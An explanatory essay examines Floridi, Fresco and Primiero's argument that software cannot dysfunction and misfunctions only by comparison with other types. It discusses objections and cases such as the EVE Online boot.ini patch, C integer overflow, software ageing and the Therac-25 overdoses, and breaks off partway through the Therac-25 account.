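# Can software malfunction? The argument of Floridi, Fresco and Primiero

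## What it means for an artefact to malfunction

An artefact is a thing that people make for a purpose, such as a screwdriver, an oven or a word processor. Philosophers of technology call that purpose its function. Artefacts sometimes fail at their functions or do harm while performing them, and "malfunction" is the general word for both. People use the same word when a program crashes or returns a wrong answer, and a simple argument supports them. Software is an artefact with a function, and things with functions can fail at them, so software should be able to malfunction in the same sense as a screwdriver or an oven.

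Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, reject that conclusion. They argue that a copy of a program cannot "dysfunction" and, taken in isolation, does not "misfunction", and that a type of software misfunctions only by comparison with other types. On this view, what people call a software malfunction is a design error or a hardware fault. Both quoted verbs are technical terms. The three philosophers define them for ordinary artefacts before turning to software, and much of their argument depends on those definitions.

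### Function, specification and design

"Function" here means what an artefact is meant to do, not a mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs. The two senses are easy to confuse when the artefact is a program.

Floridi and colleagues use a screwdriver to show how makers turn a function into an object. The makers start from a specification, a statement of what the tool must do, which here is to turn screws. They pick a kind of action that would achieve this, rotation. Then they need a design, a plan for how the tool will meet its specification. Here the plan is a tip that fits the head of the screw and turns it clockwise or anticlockwise. Finally they choose materials and build the tool. Each step can go wrong in its own way. Someone who proposes to turn screws by hitting them has picked the wrong action. A tip that does not fit the screw is a design mistake, and a glass screwdriver has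 the right shape but the wrong material. Tools with the same function can also have different structures. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* points out, an all-metal screwdriver and an electric one do the same job with very different parts.

The argument also depends on the distinction between types and tokens. A type is a kind of artefact, such as a particular model of camera, and a token is one instance of it, such as the camera in somebody's drawer. Faults in the specification or design affect the type, and so every token of it, while faults in the material or assembly affect single tokens. One object can be a token of several types at once (an Olympus Infinity Twin, a film camera, a camera), so one can sensibly judge it only after settling which type and function are in question. Floridi and colleagues call this choosing a level of abstraction,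 the degree of detail at which one describes and judges a system.

### Why functions seem to bring malfunction with them

The premise that things with functions can fail at them is an old one. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) calls it "an obvious fact about function categories" that their members can always be defective. On this view, a word like "brake" groups objects by what they are supposed to do, so a brake that has seized up is still a brake, because its job is still to stop the car. Lynne Rudder Baker's *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* likewise holds that telephones can always malfunction simply because they are telephones.

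Philosophers have used this point to test theories of function. If an artefact's function is just whatever its physical make-up enables it to do, then a kettle that cannot boil water does not have the function of boiling water, so its failure to boil water is not a malfunction. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives this as the main drawback of such "causal-role" theories. Millikan made the related complaint that every account of function that leaves out an item's history deals badly with items that cannot perform their functions.

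If software has functions but its tokens cannot dysfunction, Millikan's generalisation is false, as Floridi and colleagues explicitly say. Anyone who wants to keep the generalisation has to conclude that software is not an artefact in the same sense as a kettle.

### Where the paper came from

The paper began as a collaboration between Floridi and Jesse Hughes, and Floridi, Fresco and Primiero thank Hughes in the acknowledgements for permission to reuse earlier work. In *An artifact is to use*, Hughes (2009) had defined malfunction as an inability to perform as well as "normal" tokens of the same type. The 2015 definition of dysfunction keeps that comparison almost unchanged.

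The other ancestor is Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, a classification of the ways in which a computing system can fail to compute what it should. It separates errors of design from errors of functioning, which its authors also call operational malfunctions. Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, who denies that either kind is really a miscomputation, traces the split to a similar one that Alan Turing drew in 1950. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, summarise the finer categories:

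- Mistakes are conceptual errors, as when a designer misunderstands what the client wanted.
- Failures are mismatches between one stage and the next, for example an algorithm that does not do what the specification demands.
- Slips are errors in the code itself, where a programmer breaks a rule of the programming language.
- Operational malfunctions are hardware failures that occur while the system is running.

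People make the errors in the first three categories before the program runs. Only errors in the last category resemble a kettle breaking, and Fresco and Primiero concluded that "malfunction", as philosophers of artefacts normally use the word, covers just one type of miscomputation. The 2015 paper keeps the division between design and operation, and the view that design errors are attributable to whoever produced the system.

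### Dysfunction

Dysfunction, the more familiar way for an artefact to go wrong, means that it does less than it should. Floridi and colleagues limit the idea in two ways. First, dysfunction is a lack of capacity, so a single poor performance is little evidence of it. A sound anti-aircraft missile may miss, but one that could not hit the targets its makers built it for is dysfunctional. Second, the capacity must belong to the artefact's proper function. A telephone that makes a poor doorstop is not a dysfunctioning doorstop, because stopping doors is not its proper function. Without this second limit, as Maarten Franssen shows in *The normativity of artefacts* (2006), a sugar cube would be a malfunctioning aeroplane because it cannot fly anyone from Amsterdam to Dublin.

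Under Definition 1 of the 2015 paper, a token *t* of type *T* dysfunctions if and only if *t* performs its function *F* less reliably or less effectively than one may justifiably expect of tokens of *T*.

Failing to work "reliably" is a different fault from failing to work "effectively". A car's starter motor either starts the engine or does not. If the motor has lost a few teeth, it will still work most of the time, but it will fail now and then when the gap lines up with the flywheel. It fails more often than normal motors of its type, so it is unreliable. A windscreen wiper can work more or less well. An old, cracked wiper may sweep the glass every time but leave it streaked, which makes it ineffective.

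Definition 1 compares a token with its own type. A cheap dart gun need not shoot as straight as an expensive professional one, and it does not dysfunction so long as it hits the target as often as working guns of its type. The comparison has to be with working guns because a broken one still dysfunctions even if other broken ones are just as bad. If a model of ballpoint pen writes poorly on most kinds of paper, each pen may still perform as well as one can expect of that model, in which case none of them dysfunctions. Floridi and colleagues are reluctant to say that such pens function properly, and say only that the type is badly designed. Franssen also doubts that types can malfunction, but for a different reason. If no copy of a product works, it is hard to see how anyone could identify it as what it is supposed to be, let alone sell it.

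The definition depends heavily on the words "justifiably expect", which the paper leaves for later analysis. Someone who buys the bad pen presumably expects it to write because it is a pen, whatever the model. The definition excludes that expectation only if "its type" means the model. Floridi and colleagues see this difficulty and allow that if every Olympus Infinity Twin failed to take pictures, one might describe the model as dysfunctioning in comparison with the more general type "camera". But they treat this as an alternative way of talking and say that, strictly, only tokens can dysfunction.

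### Misfunction

An artefact can also do everything it should but have an unwanted, avoidable side effect in normal use. Floridi and colleagues call this misfunction. The paper's first example comes from a recall notice for certain Olympus film cameras. They took good pictures, but a defect in the flash circuit made them prone to overheat, which could burn the user. Another example is a gas range that its maker sold without an adequate heat shield underneath. It cooked food properly but tended to scorch the kitchen floor.

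Misfunction and dysfunction often occur together. A water heater that gives off carbon monoxide misfunctions, usually because a seal inside it dysfunctions. If a car squeals because its belt is slipping, the same fault is a dysfunction of the belt and a misfunction of the car. The oven is a clearer case of misfunction alone, since none of its parts had failed and it never had the part that would have protected the floor.

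Floridi, Fresco and Primiero take an artefact's function to be the positive effect that its use should bring about. A camera's function is to take pictures, and "without burning the user" is a constraint on how it does this. One might object that the constraint belongs in the function, so that a camera that burns people fails at its function. Misfunction would then be only dysfunction with an incomplete description of the function, and one notion of malfunction would be enough. They answer that a full description could never be finished, because a camera should also take pictures without disturbing other appliances, making distracting noises, giving off smoke or smelling foul, and any list of such harms will end with "and so on".

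This argument works against building every possible harm into an artefact's function, but it is less convincing against building in just one. A manufacturer can include a maximum surface temperature in a camera's specification, and the list of requirements will still be finite. At that level of description, an overheating camera does fail to do something it was meant to do. Floridi and colleagues leave room for this, since they say the endless list arises when nobody has fixed a level of abstraction. The distinction between dysfunction and misfunction still holds, but where the line falls depends partly on what somebody chose to specify.

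### Avoidable and unavoidable harm

Many artefacts have bad side effects without misfunctioning. A petrol car pollutes, but people don't treat that as a fault to be repaired. So the definition of misfunction must distinguish the car's exhaust from the oven's scorch marks.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero begin with Franssen, who explained malfunction through reasons for action. On his account, to call *x* a malfunctioning *K* is to say that *x* has features that give a person a reason not to use *x* for what *K*s are for. The definition is restricted to the proper use, since a burnt-out iron is no good for ironing but can still serve as a paperweight. It covers both dysfunction and misfunction, but it is too broad, because the pollution a car causes is a reason not to drive it even when the car works properly.

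If the reason had to be decisive, the polluting car would not count as malfunctioning, because most people do not regard its fumes as decisive. The oven that ruins the floor still would, because hardly anyone would knowingly buy one. Floridi and colleagues object that this stricter test excludes too much. A car that makes a horrible squealing noise may still be worth driving, yet something is plainly wrong with it. Franssen had already declined to require a conclusive reason, on other grounds, because a bank robber whose gun has jammed may still get the money by waving it about.

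According to the 2015 paper, the difference between the cases is whether the harm is avoidable. Cars can carry people without squealing, and ovens can cook without scorching floors, but burning petrol always produces pollution. The fact that most ovens leave the floor undamaged matters as evidence that the harm is avoidable, not because the test depends on how common the harm is. An effect counts as avoidable only if people can get an alternative of comparable usefulness without extraordinary effort. An electric car with nowhere to charge it would not qualify as such an alternative.

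Under this test, a car could go from working properly to misfunctioning without any change to the car itself. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero accept this curious result. Writing in 2014, they noted that vehicles with little or no exhaust were becoming widely available at comparable cost, and they expected that people might come to see pollution as a misfunction. They explain this as a change in the level of abstraction at which people judge the car. It seems simpler to say that misfunction, unlike a cracked wiper, depends partly on what other people have learned to build.

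### Token misfunction and type misfunction

Avoidability enters the formal definitions as their third condition. By Definition 3, a token *t* misfunctions if and only if:

1. using *t* produces certain side effects;
2. those side effects give one a reason not to use *t*; and
3. the "normal" tokens of its type are free of such side effects.

A single overheating camera from an otherwise sound batch meets all three conditions. It gets hot in use, the heat is a reason to stop using it, and the other cameras in the batch stay cool.

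The oven does not fit Definition 3. Every range of that model lacked the shield, so there is no normal token of the type that spares the floor, and the third condition fails. Definition 4 is for cases like this. A type *T* misfunctions if and only if:

1. using tokens of *T* typically produces certain side effects;
2. those side effects give one a reason not to use tokens of *T*; and
3. there are, in principle, comparable types with the same function that do not produce them.

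Other models of oven satisfy the third condition. A repairer can fix one bad camera by making it like others of the same model. If the whole model overheats, there is no good example to copy, and the maker has to recall the model. Floridi and colleagues connect this practical difference with the law on faulty products.

The phrase "in principle" fits poorly with the discussion of cars. A clean car was possible in principle long before anyone could buy one, so by that standard petrol cars have misfunctioned all along. Avoiding this conclusion means reading the word "comparable" alone as requiring that the alternative be available.

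Floridi and colleagues raise a further difficulty themselves. Suppose that types *X* and *Y* have the same function, but each has a bad side effect that the other lacks. By Definition 4, each then misfunctions by comparison with the other, although neither is a sound example of how the thing should work. Floridi and colleagues conclude that *X* and *Y* can only be compared indirectly, through a more general type to which both belong, and that the standard for both is a type *Z* that meets the intended design with neither side effect, whether or not anyone has ever made one.

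## The argument that software cannot malfunction

A screwdriver can go wrong because of bad design, bad manufacture or wear. Floridi and colleagues argue that software can go wrong only through bad design. Every copy of a program is the same, and a copy has no parts that wear out. If one copy behaves differently from the rest, the cause must be the machine that runs it.

### How people make software

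Floridi, Fresco and Primiero use the example of a short C program that calculates factorials. The factorial of a positive whole number is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, and the factorial of 0 is 1 by convention. The program returns 1 if the input is 0. Otherwise it multiplies the input by the factorial of the next lower number, which it finds by running the same procedure again. For the input 3, this gives 3 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 6.

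The program goes through the same stages as a screwdriver, with one addition:

| Stage | Screwdriver | Factorial program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | To turn screws | To obtain the factorial of an integer |
| Function definition | Rotational movement | A mapping from integers to integers |
| Design | A tip that fits the screw and turns it either way | The algorithm: return 1 for 0, otherwise multiply the input by the factorial of the input minus 1 |
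| Programming | None | The algorithm written in C |
| Physical implementation | Suitable materials, such as metal and plastic | A computer with enough memory |

People can make a mistake at any of these stages. They might define the function over the wrong kind of number, such as the real numbers. They might choose an algorithm that adds where it should multiply, so the input 3 gives 7 instead of 6. A programmer might write a sound algorithm incorrectly in C. At the last stage, the computer may have too little memory or break.

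Making software involves a stage, programming, that making a screwdriver does not. A toolmaker's design already describes the object, whereas a programmer has to translate the algorithm into a further language. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero locate the difference between software and other artefacts in this extra stage. It matters to their argument because people finish it before anyone makes a copy. Otherwise, it would only give people one more chance to make a mistake.

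The factorial program contains a design error that the paper does not mention. Its specification covers all integers, but negative integers have no factorial. Given −1, the program moves on to −2, then −3, and gets further from 0 until it runs out of memory. Every copy of the program has this flaw. The computer's memory is sound, although a user who saw the crash might suspect a hardware fault.

### Programs, software types and copies

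Floridi and colleagues identify a program with its source code, the text that a programmer writes. The medium makes no difference, so a correct listing on a sheet of paper is a program. Two programs that implement the same algorithm in different languages are two tokens of a single program type, because they have the same function.

In the paper, software means a sequence of instructions that a machine can execute. A compiler translates the source code into instructions for a particular kind of computer, and the compiled program is the software type. A linker then joins the compiled pieces into one executable file. A software token is a particular copy of that file, such as the copy of Skype on someone's laptop.

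Floridi and colleagues admit that these copies are awkward objects, because each one must be stored on a physical medium. If a scratch on a CD-ROM corrupts one instruction and the program then does something harmful, one could say that either the software or the disc malfunctioned. Floridi and colleagues consider this debatable, but their first thesis requires them to say that the disc did.

### Thesis 1: a copy cannot dysfunction

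Thesis 1 is that a software token cannot dysfunction, since it cannot be less reliable or effective in performing its function than other tokens of the same type, independently of the hardware that runs it. Once a programmer has turned an algorithm into code, the code determines what every copy will do, so two copies can perform differently only if hardware fails. For instance, if a cooling fan stops and the processor overheats, that is an operational malfunction of the computer.

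Suppose a programmer means to write a program that multiplies *x* by *y* but types a plus sign by mistake. For 3 and 4, the user expects 12 and gets 7. Every other copy of the program also gives 7, so the fault is not particular to this copy. A driver can fix a worn starter motor by fitting a new one of the same model, but a fresh copy of this program would have the same mistake. The program also does not get worse with time. The mistake was there from the start, although a tester who happens to try 2 and 2 may miss it because the answer, 4, is correct.

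Engineers also have practical reasons to distinguish failures from design errors. *Software Never Fails*, a post on accident analysis from the blog Entropic Thoughts, defines a failure as an event in which a component stops doing what it used to do, and a design error as a constant fact about the design. A company can protect itself against a broken computer by keeping a standby database on a second computer. The standby gives much less protection against a programming error, because both machines run the same code.

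Accident investigations also support the emphasis on design. In a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that she had seen hundreds of software-related accidents in 40 years, and none involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. The Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software was safe in that rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5. These accidents are good evidence that most serious trouble begins before anyone runs a program. They are weaker evidence about who is to blame, since Leveson treats writing requirements as a job for the engineers of the whole system, not for software engineers alone.

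Floridi and colleagues also claim that, strictly, one should judge the multiplication program against *x* + *y*, and that it works by that standard. This is harder to accept, because they use "function" for what an artefact is meant to do, and nobody meant to write an adding program. Thesis 1 does not depend on this claim. Even if the program's function is still multiplication, all the copies fail at it equally, so none performs worse than the others.

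The further claim would also apply to hardware. Dewhurst applies similar reasoning to a logic gate, a circuit that combines two signals. Suppose a gate is built to respond only when both signals are on, but it changes physically and now responds when either is on. Dewhurst calls the gate a malfunctioning component but denies that it miscomputes, because it correctly follows the rule built into its new structure. If one may always replace the intended rule with the one a device actually follows, then worn-out hardware also computes correctly, and software is not special in this respect.

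A faulty compiler can also cause a wrong result. A programmer could write *x* × *y* correctly and run the program on a perfect machine, but it would still return the sum if the compiler had turned the multiplication into an addition. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero answer that a compiler is itself software, so Thesis 1 applies to it as well. Every copy of the faulty compiler makes the same mistake, so the mistake is a design error by whoever wrote the compiler. This answer keeps the division between design and hardware, but it moves the blame from the program's designer to the compiler's.

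### Thesis 2: a copy in isolation does not misfunction

An artefact misfunctions when it has avoidable side effects. Thesis 2 is that software tokens of a given type, taken in isolation, do not misfunction, since they all inherit a single design and there are no "normal" tokens to compare them with. A harmful program is therefore like the gas range that scorched kitchen floors, whose design was at fault, rather than the single overheating camera from a sound batch.

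The paper's example is a patch for the game *EVE Online*. The patch used a file called boot.ini, which was also the name of a file that Windows needed to start. Floridi and colleagues report that the patch stopped several thousand computers from starting. They trace the cause to the design and conclude that there were no normal tokens of *EVE Online* without the side effect.

Thorsteinsson (2007), writing for the game's makers in *About the boot.ini issue*, explained that the patch was a graphics upgrade released in December 2007, and that fewer than 215 users had contacted the company to report harm. The game had included its own boot.ini file since 2002. A new installation script told the computer to delete boot.ini without giving the full path to the game's folder, so the computer deleted the Windows file of that name. Every copy of the upgrade contained the same instruction, as Thesis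 2 requires.

But the copies did not all have the same effects. Windows could recover if it was on the first partition of the drive, and Thorsteinsson had installed the upgrade and restarted a computer that evening without noticing anything wrong. Five years later, in the EVE Online forum thread *The boot.ini's, we've found them* (2012), the company's development director wrote that Windows had recovered by itself in the vast majority of cases. So the copies behaved alike if the side effect was "deletes a Windows startup file", but only some of them had it if it was "stops the computer from starting", even though no hardware had failed.

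The choice of type matters as much as the choice of side effect. In a company notice, *Issue with the Upgrade from Classic to Premium*, Svarthol (2007) told players that full installations of the game did not show the problem and were safe to download. Some tokens of *EVE Online* were therefore normal, so Thesis 2 fits the case only if the type is the upgrade, not the game.

### Thesis 3: a type misfunctions only by comparison

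If every copy of a program has the same fault, one can still compare the program with others. According to Thesis 3, a software type misfunctions only in comparison with another possible type that is a token of the same "supertype", when its own tokens produce a side effect that the other type's tokens do not. A supertype is a more general type, such as "word processor", whose tokens are themselves types of software.

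Floridi and colleagues imagine a version of Microsoft Word that restarts whenever a user types some text in a left-to-right language, switches to a right-to-left language and then indents the text to the right. OpenOffice Writer does not restart when the user does the same on the same Windows machine. Word therefore misfunctions in a loose sense, because anyone who writes in both English and Hebrew has a reason to avoid this version, and a word processor can handle these steps without restarting, as Writer does.

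Two programs must do the same job for a comparison between them to show that one misfunctions. Comparing Word with Skype, for example, cannot show that Word misfunctions. Word can be compared with Writer even if Word has extra features, as long as Writer has all of Word's essential ones.

An anonymous referee asked what would happen if Word were the only word processor. Word would still restart at the wrong moment, but there would be no Writer to compare it with. One could compare Word with its own correct specification, which amounts to Word without the restarts. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero reject this as vacuous, because it only compares a faulty program with one that lacks the fault and may not exist. They appeal instead to the supertype, word processor. If one describes the requirements for a word processor generally enough, another program could in principle meet them, and Word misfunctions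 if that program would not restart at the wrong moment. If the description also fixes details such as the programming language and the type of computer, there may be nothing left to compare Word with, so one cannot say that Word misfunctions as a type.

This answer is closer to the rejected one than Floridi, Fresco and Primiero suggest, since the second word processor may not exist either. But it does add that the standard comes from what word processors in general have to do, so a side effect that no possible word processor could avoid would not count against Word.

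Floridi and colleagues defend type misfunction but then doubt whether it is genuine because, they argue, it can always be reduced to errors of design and specification. They do not apply this test to the gas range, which they call a clear case of a type that misfunctions even though its missing heat shield was also a design error. If a design error can make an oven misfunction, it is hard to see why it cannot do the same to a word processor.

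### What Floridi, Fresco and Primiero conclude

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero use Thesis 1 to reject Millikan's generalisation about function categories. They also conclude that software is not an artefact in the same sense as a screwdriver. Software is an artefact in the sense that people make it, but so is a poem, and they consider that sense too broad to be informative. Raymond Turner, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, disagrees. On his account, an artefact has a function and a structure that carries it out, and each layer of a computing system supplies the structure for the layer above. For example, an algorithm carries out a specification, and code carries out an algorithm. Software therefore meets the usual definition of a technical artefact on this account, whether or not its copies can wear out.

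Floridi, Fresco and Primiero also conclude that "software malfunctions" are typically design errors, "for which only the designer can be deemed responsible". The *EVE Online* case supports part of this. Thorsteinsson accepted the blame for the company and declined to pass it to Microsoft, although Windows did not protect its own startup files. But "the designer" was a large group. Someone had chosen the file name in 2001, others wrote and tested the script in 2007, and the installer came from another firm, whose documentation said that the path "should" be complete when it had to be. The rule excludes software from blame without showing how to divide the blame among people. De Haas and Houkes (2025) also argue, in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, that the rule relies on two untenable assumptions, which they call complete control and self-containedness.

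### How much depends on perfect copying

Two further objections are not in the paper but follow from applying its definitions to its own examples. The first compares the badly designed model of ballpoint pen with the program that adds instead of multiplying. Neither the individual pens nor the program dysfunctions by Definition 1, so design errors do not distinguish software from pens. The difference is that a pen can also leave the factory with a bent tip and then write worse than other pens of its model. If a factory could make identical pens that never wore out, those pens could not dysfunction either.

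Copies of software can vary, just as real pens do. The paper defines a software token as a particular copy stored on a physical medium, and the copy on the scratched CD-ROM differs from the others. One could deny that this copy dysfunctions by treating the scratch as damage to the disc and not to the software, but nobody says that a bent tip is damage to the metal and not to the pen. One could also say that the scratched copy now contains different instructions and so is no longer a token of the same type. That would preserve Thesis 1, but the same reasoning would imply that pens cannot dysfunction either, because a bent pen would no longer be a token of its model.

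The faulty compiler raises the same problem without any damage. Suppose two firms compile the same correct multiplication program, one with a good compiler and the other with a bad one. Given 3 and 4 on perfect hardware, the first firm's executable returns 12 and the second's returns 7. Floridi and colleagues write that the tokens of a software type all implement the same underlying program. By that definition, the two executables would be tokens of one type, and one would be less reliable than the other. But they also identify the software type with the compiled program, which would put the executables in different types. Thesis 1 requires this second, narrower definition. It then comes close to the claim that copies with the same instructions will do the same thing on sound machines, which is true but not very surprising.

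Software and pens do differ in how people manufacture them, since people can copy a file exactly but no factory can do that with a pen. This difference does not show that software has a special relation to its function.

### Could a software type dysfunction?

The other objection starts from Floridi and colleagues' concession that a camera model might dysfunction relative to the more general type "camera". In Thesis 3 they likewise treat Word and Writer as tokens of a supertype. They use this comparison with a supertype only for software misfunction, but their definition of dysfunction seems to fit just as well.

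Suppose a program multiplies correctly except that it gets the sign wrong when one of the numbers is negative. It is less reliable than one may justifiably expect, compared with multiplication programs in general. It resembles the starter motor with missing teeth. Even the imaginary version of Word fits this description, because if it restarts when a user indents some text, it also fails to indent the text.

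Floridi, Fresco and Primiero could insist that, strictly speaking, only tokens dysfunction, but Thesis 3 already depends on treating types as tokens. They could also say that all such faults are design errors, but the oven's fault was also a design error. The more consistent position is that a software type can dysfunction relative to its supertype in the same loose sense in which it can misfunction. They could then keep Theses 1 and 2 but would have to drop the broader claim in their abstract that software "understood as type" cannot dysfunction.

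The change also weakens the case against Millikan. A function category such as "brake" covers every model of brake, and the matching category for software is something like "multiplication program". All the copies that get the sign wrong belong to that category as defective members. Thesis 1 gives a counterexample to Millikan only if the category is limited to copies of one compiled program. Those copies are grouped by their exact sequence of instructions, so it is doubtful that they form a function category at all.

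## The case that software can malfunction

Thesis 1 is hard to attack if a software type is one exact sequence of instructions, because the same instructions give the same results on equally sound machines. De Haas and Houkes dispute that the instructions determine what a machine will do. They argue that a computer can perform badly even when no hardware has failed and nobody has made a design error. If they are right, the two explanations in the 2015 paper do not cover every case, and software may malfunction.

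### Complete control and self-containedness

De Haas and Houkes point out that the argument concerns responsibility as well as classification. If every problem that is not a hardware failure is a design error, then software engineers are responsible for more of their products' problems than the makers of other artefacts are. An oven's maker can blame a fault on careless installation or ten years of wear, while a programmer can blame only the computer.

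De Haas and Houkes find two assumptions behind the 2015 paper's conclusion. The first, complete control, is that engineers fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write. The second, self-containedness, is that software is a closed unit that fixes the machine's behaviour by itself. According to de Haas and Houkes, both assumptions appear throughout the software engineering literature, so the 2015 paper is not unusual in relying on them.

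The paper does not list either assumption as a premise, but its wording gives some support to the charge that it relies on them. Floridi and colleagues describe a program as usually a "single, complete and self-contained ordered sequence of instructions", and they write that a software token "will always satisfy its design". They add that a program may be spread across several devices and may need parts from a software library before it can run, but they do not use these qualifications in their defence of Thesis 1.

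De Haas and Houkes reject complete control partly because software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. This is a good reason to doubt that the designer is always to blame, but a weaker reason to doubt that such faults are design errors. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero could accept the point about complexity and still classify them that way, because even a mistake that nobody could have found has been in every copy from the start.

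The other reason is more damaging. De Haas and Houkes observe that many people and processes now stand between the engineer and the running machine, both when a program is made and when it runs. They argue that performance can therefore vary for the worse without a hardware failure or a design error.

The trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show how this might happen. In Entropic Thoughts' account, a failed deployment had left old code on one of the firm's servers. An operator then switched on a feature without knowing that the same switch activated the old code on that server. The firm lost $440 million in 45 minutes, although the old code traded exactly as its programmers had designed it to.

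Floridi and colleagues can answer this case with a footnote, where they say that two versions of a program may differ in design and so may not be instances of the same algorithm. On this view, the odd server was running a different type of software, and Thesis 1 still holds. But it is hard to say where the design error was. The old code did what it was written to do, so the error must lie in how the firm installed its programs and switched them on. If "design" covers that, almost anything that goes wrong on a working computer will count as a design error, and we learn little from the claim that there is always one.

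Some of this mediation happens after the software has been copied. Java and JavaScript programs usually run through a just-in-time compiler, which translates parts of a program into machine instructions while the program runs. What it translates, and how, often depends on how the program has behaved so far. Two identical copies on identical laptops can therefore execute different machine instructions. If the compiler is correct, both copies will give the same answers, but one may be slower. Definition 1 counts lower effectiveness as dysfunction.

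Floridi, Fresco and Primiero treat the difference between compiled and interpreted languages as insignificant for their discussion. They could add that a just-in-time compiler is also software, and that it would treat both copies alike if both users did the same things. This defence of Thesis 1 is fair, but it gives up self-containedness, because what the machine executes then depends on more than the copy.

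### The factorial of 13

In their own summary of the article, de Haas and Houkes mention the complexity of both computer architectures and software. The factorial program from the 2015 paper is simple enough to show why architecture matters.

The program returns its answer as a "long", one of C's types of whole number. C sets a minimum size for a long but leaves the exact size to the platform. Microsoft's compilers for Windows give it 32 bits, while compilers for 64-bit Macs and Linux machines normally give it 64. The largest number that fits in a 32-bit long is 2,147,483,647, so the same source code gives different results:

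| Input | Correct factorial | With a 32-bit long | With a 64-bit long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 479,001,600 | Correct | Correct |
| 13 | 6,227,020,800 | Wrong, typically 1,932,053,504 | Correct |
| 20 | 2,432,902,008,176,640,000 | Wrong | Correct |
| 21 | 51,090,942,171,709,440,000 | Wrong | Wrong |

The answer for 13 is wrong because the machine drops the bits that do not fit. The hardware has not failed. Both compilers follow the rules of C, so Floridi and colleagues cannot blame a faulty compiler the way they do in their reply about compiler bugs.

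As with the faulty compiler, whether the Windows and Mac builds are tokens of one type depends on which of the paper's definitions one uses. Under the narrower definition, they are two types. But Floridi and colleagues also describe copies as packages of one program for different machines. By that description, the two builds belong to one type, the Windows build is less reliable for inputs from 13 to 20, and Thesis 1 is false.

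They also have a good case for calling this a design error. The specification asks for the factorial of an integer, without an upper limit, and even the 64-bit build fails at 21. A long was therefore the wrong choice on both systems, although the Windows build fails at a smaller input.

This answer is harder to defend if the example changes slightly. Suppose a client needs factorials only up to 20 and uses only Macs. The programmer writes the same code, and it meets the specification on every input. Years later, somebody compiles it for Windows and gets a wrong answer for 13. One could blame the person who moved the program, or say that a careful programmer would have chosen a type with a guaranteed size. Either way, nobody can find the error by reading the code alone, because the same code is correct on a Mac.

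The example therefore counts against self-containedness, at least if the software is the source code. It gives less support to the stronger claim that performance can vary without any design error, because someone made an avoidable mistake.

### Programs that get worse as they run

*When Good Software Goes Bad* (2014) explains that, in theory, a working software system should keep working as long as its hardware stays intact. Yet engineers also talk about "software ageing", in which a program that has been running for a long time becomes slow or unreliable and recovers when restarted.

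Suppose a hotel's booking program reserves a little memory for each request and sometimes fails to release it. The program works well on the first day. After three weeks the memory is nearly full, and the program starts to reject bookings. The operator restarts it, and it works well for another three weeks. The hardware is sound throughout, and the program's file on the disk has not changed.

If one server started running this program three weeks ago and another started an identical copy this morning, the older run is less reliable. This looks very much like dysfunction.

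Floridi, Fresco and Primiero could reply that a software token is a copy of an executable file, and that the file has not got worse. But their conclusion is about "executed software tokens", and they recommend judging software at the level of execution. A file takes no bookings unless someone runs it, so it is hard to say how reliably an unexecuted file performs its function.

They could also reply that the program has failed to release memory from the start. Every copy would degrade in the same way if it received the same requests, so the fault is a design error. That is true, but a design error can make a token dysfunction. If a manufacturer makes starter motors from metal that is too soft, they may all lose teeth after five years. A motor that has lost teeth starts the car less often than a sound one of the same model, and most people would agree that it has broken.

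If Floridi and colleagues insisted on comparing a three-week-old run of a program only with other three-week-old runs, they would have to explain why runs differ from broken dart guns, for which they reject a similar restriction.

Software ageing is a better counterexample to Thesis 1 than the factorial of 13, because the two runs use exactly the same instructions. But it does not help de Haas and Houkes show that performance can vary without a design error, because the booking program plainly contains one.

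### Dewhurst's objection

De Haas and Houkes think the 2015 paper recognises too few kinds of failure. Dewhurst (2014), in *Mechanistic miscomputation*, had already objected that Fresco and Primiero recognised too many, because they counted design errors as miscomputations.

Dewhurst's objection concerns the mechanistic account of computation, on which computing is something a physical mechanism does. He argues that if a mechanism is physically functioning correctly, an error by someone outside it, such as a programmer, cannot make it miscompute. A machine that runs the mistyped multiplication program, for example, correctly computes a sum. Dewhurst thinks Fresco and Primiero partly recognise this by separating design errors from errors of functioning, but do not follow it through.

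On this view, neither the Windows build of the factorial program nor the ageing booking program miscomputes, because the processor carries out every instruction properly. They may still malfunction, because the 2015 paper defines dysfunction by whether an artefact does what people made it to do, rather than by whether a mechanism follows its instructions.

De Haas has since kept these questions apart in *An intentionalist understanding of software functions* (2026), arguing that the function of a piece of software should reflect the effect its designer intended. By that standard, the function of a program that somebody wrote to multiply is multiplication, and the program fails at that function however well the machine adds. Dewhurst's point therefore helps Floridi and colleagues only if we judge the program by its instructions, as they do when they say it should count as an adding program.

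### The Therac-25 accidents

Engineers also disagree about whether software can malfunction. A post on Entropic Thoughts draws on system-theoretic accident analysis, which looks for the causes of accidents in the interactions between parts as well as in broken parts. It argues that software is pure design and so never fails. An engineer could object that code is only an attempt to carry out a design. If a programmer has a sound algorithm but types it wrongly, the fault is in the software and not in the design, just as a badly cast screwdriver can be faulty when its drawing is correct.

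One of the post's examples is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that gave six people massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. According to the post, the machine had an unwanted "emergent feature", one that arises from the interaction of several parts. An operator who typed fast enough could switch on a high-power beam while a patient was in its path. The post treats this fault as part of the design because it was consistently reproducible. An engineer who separates code from design might say instead that the design was sound and the programmer had coded it badly.

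Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, give enough detail to check both readings. In March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She quickly corrected the entry and turned on the beam. The machine stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator told it to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months later. In April, the same sequence of events occurred with a second patient at the centre, who also died.

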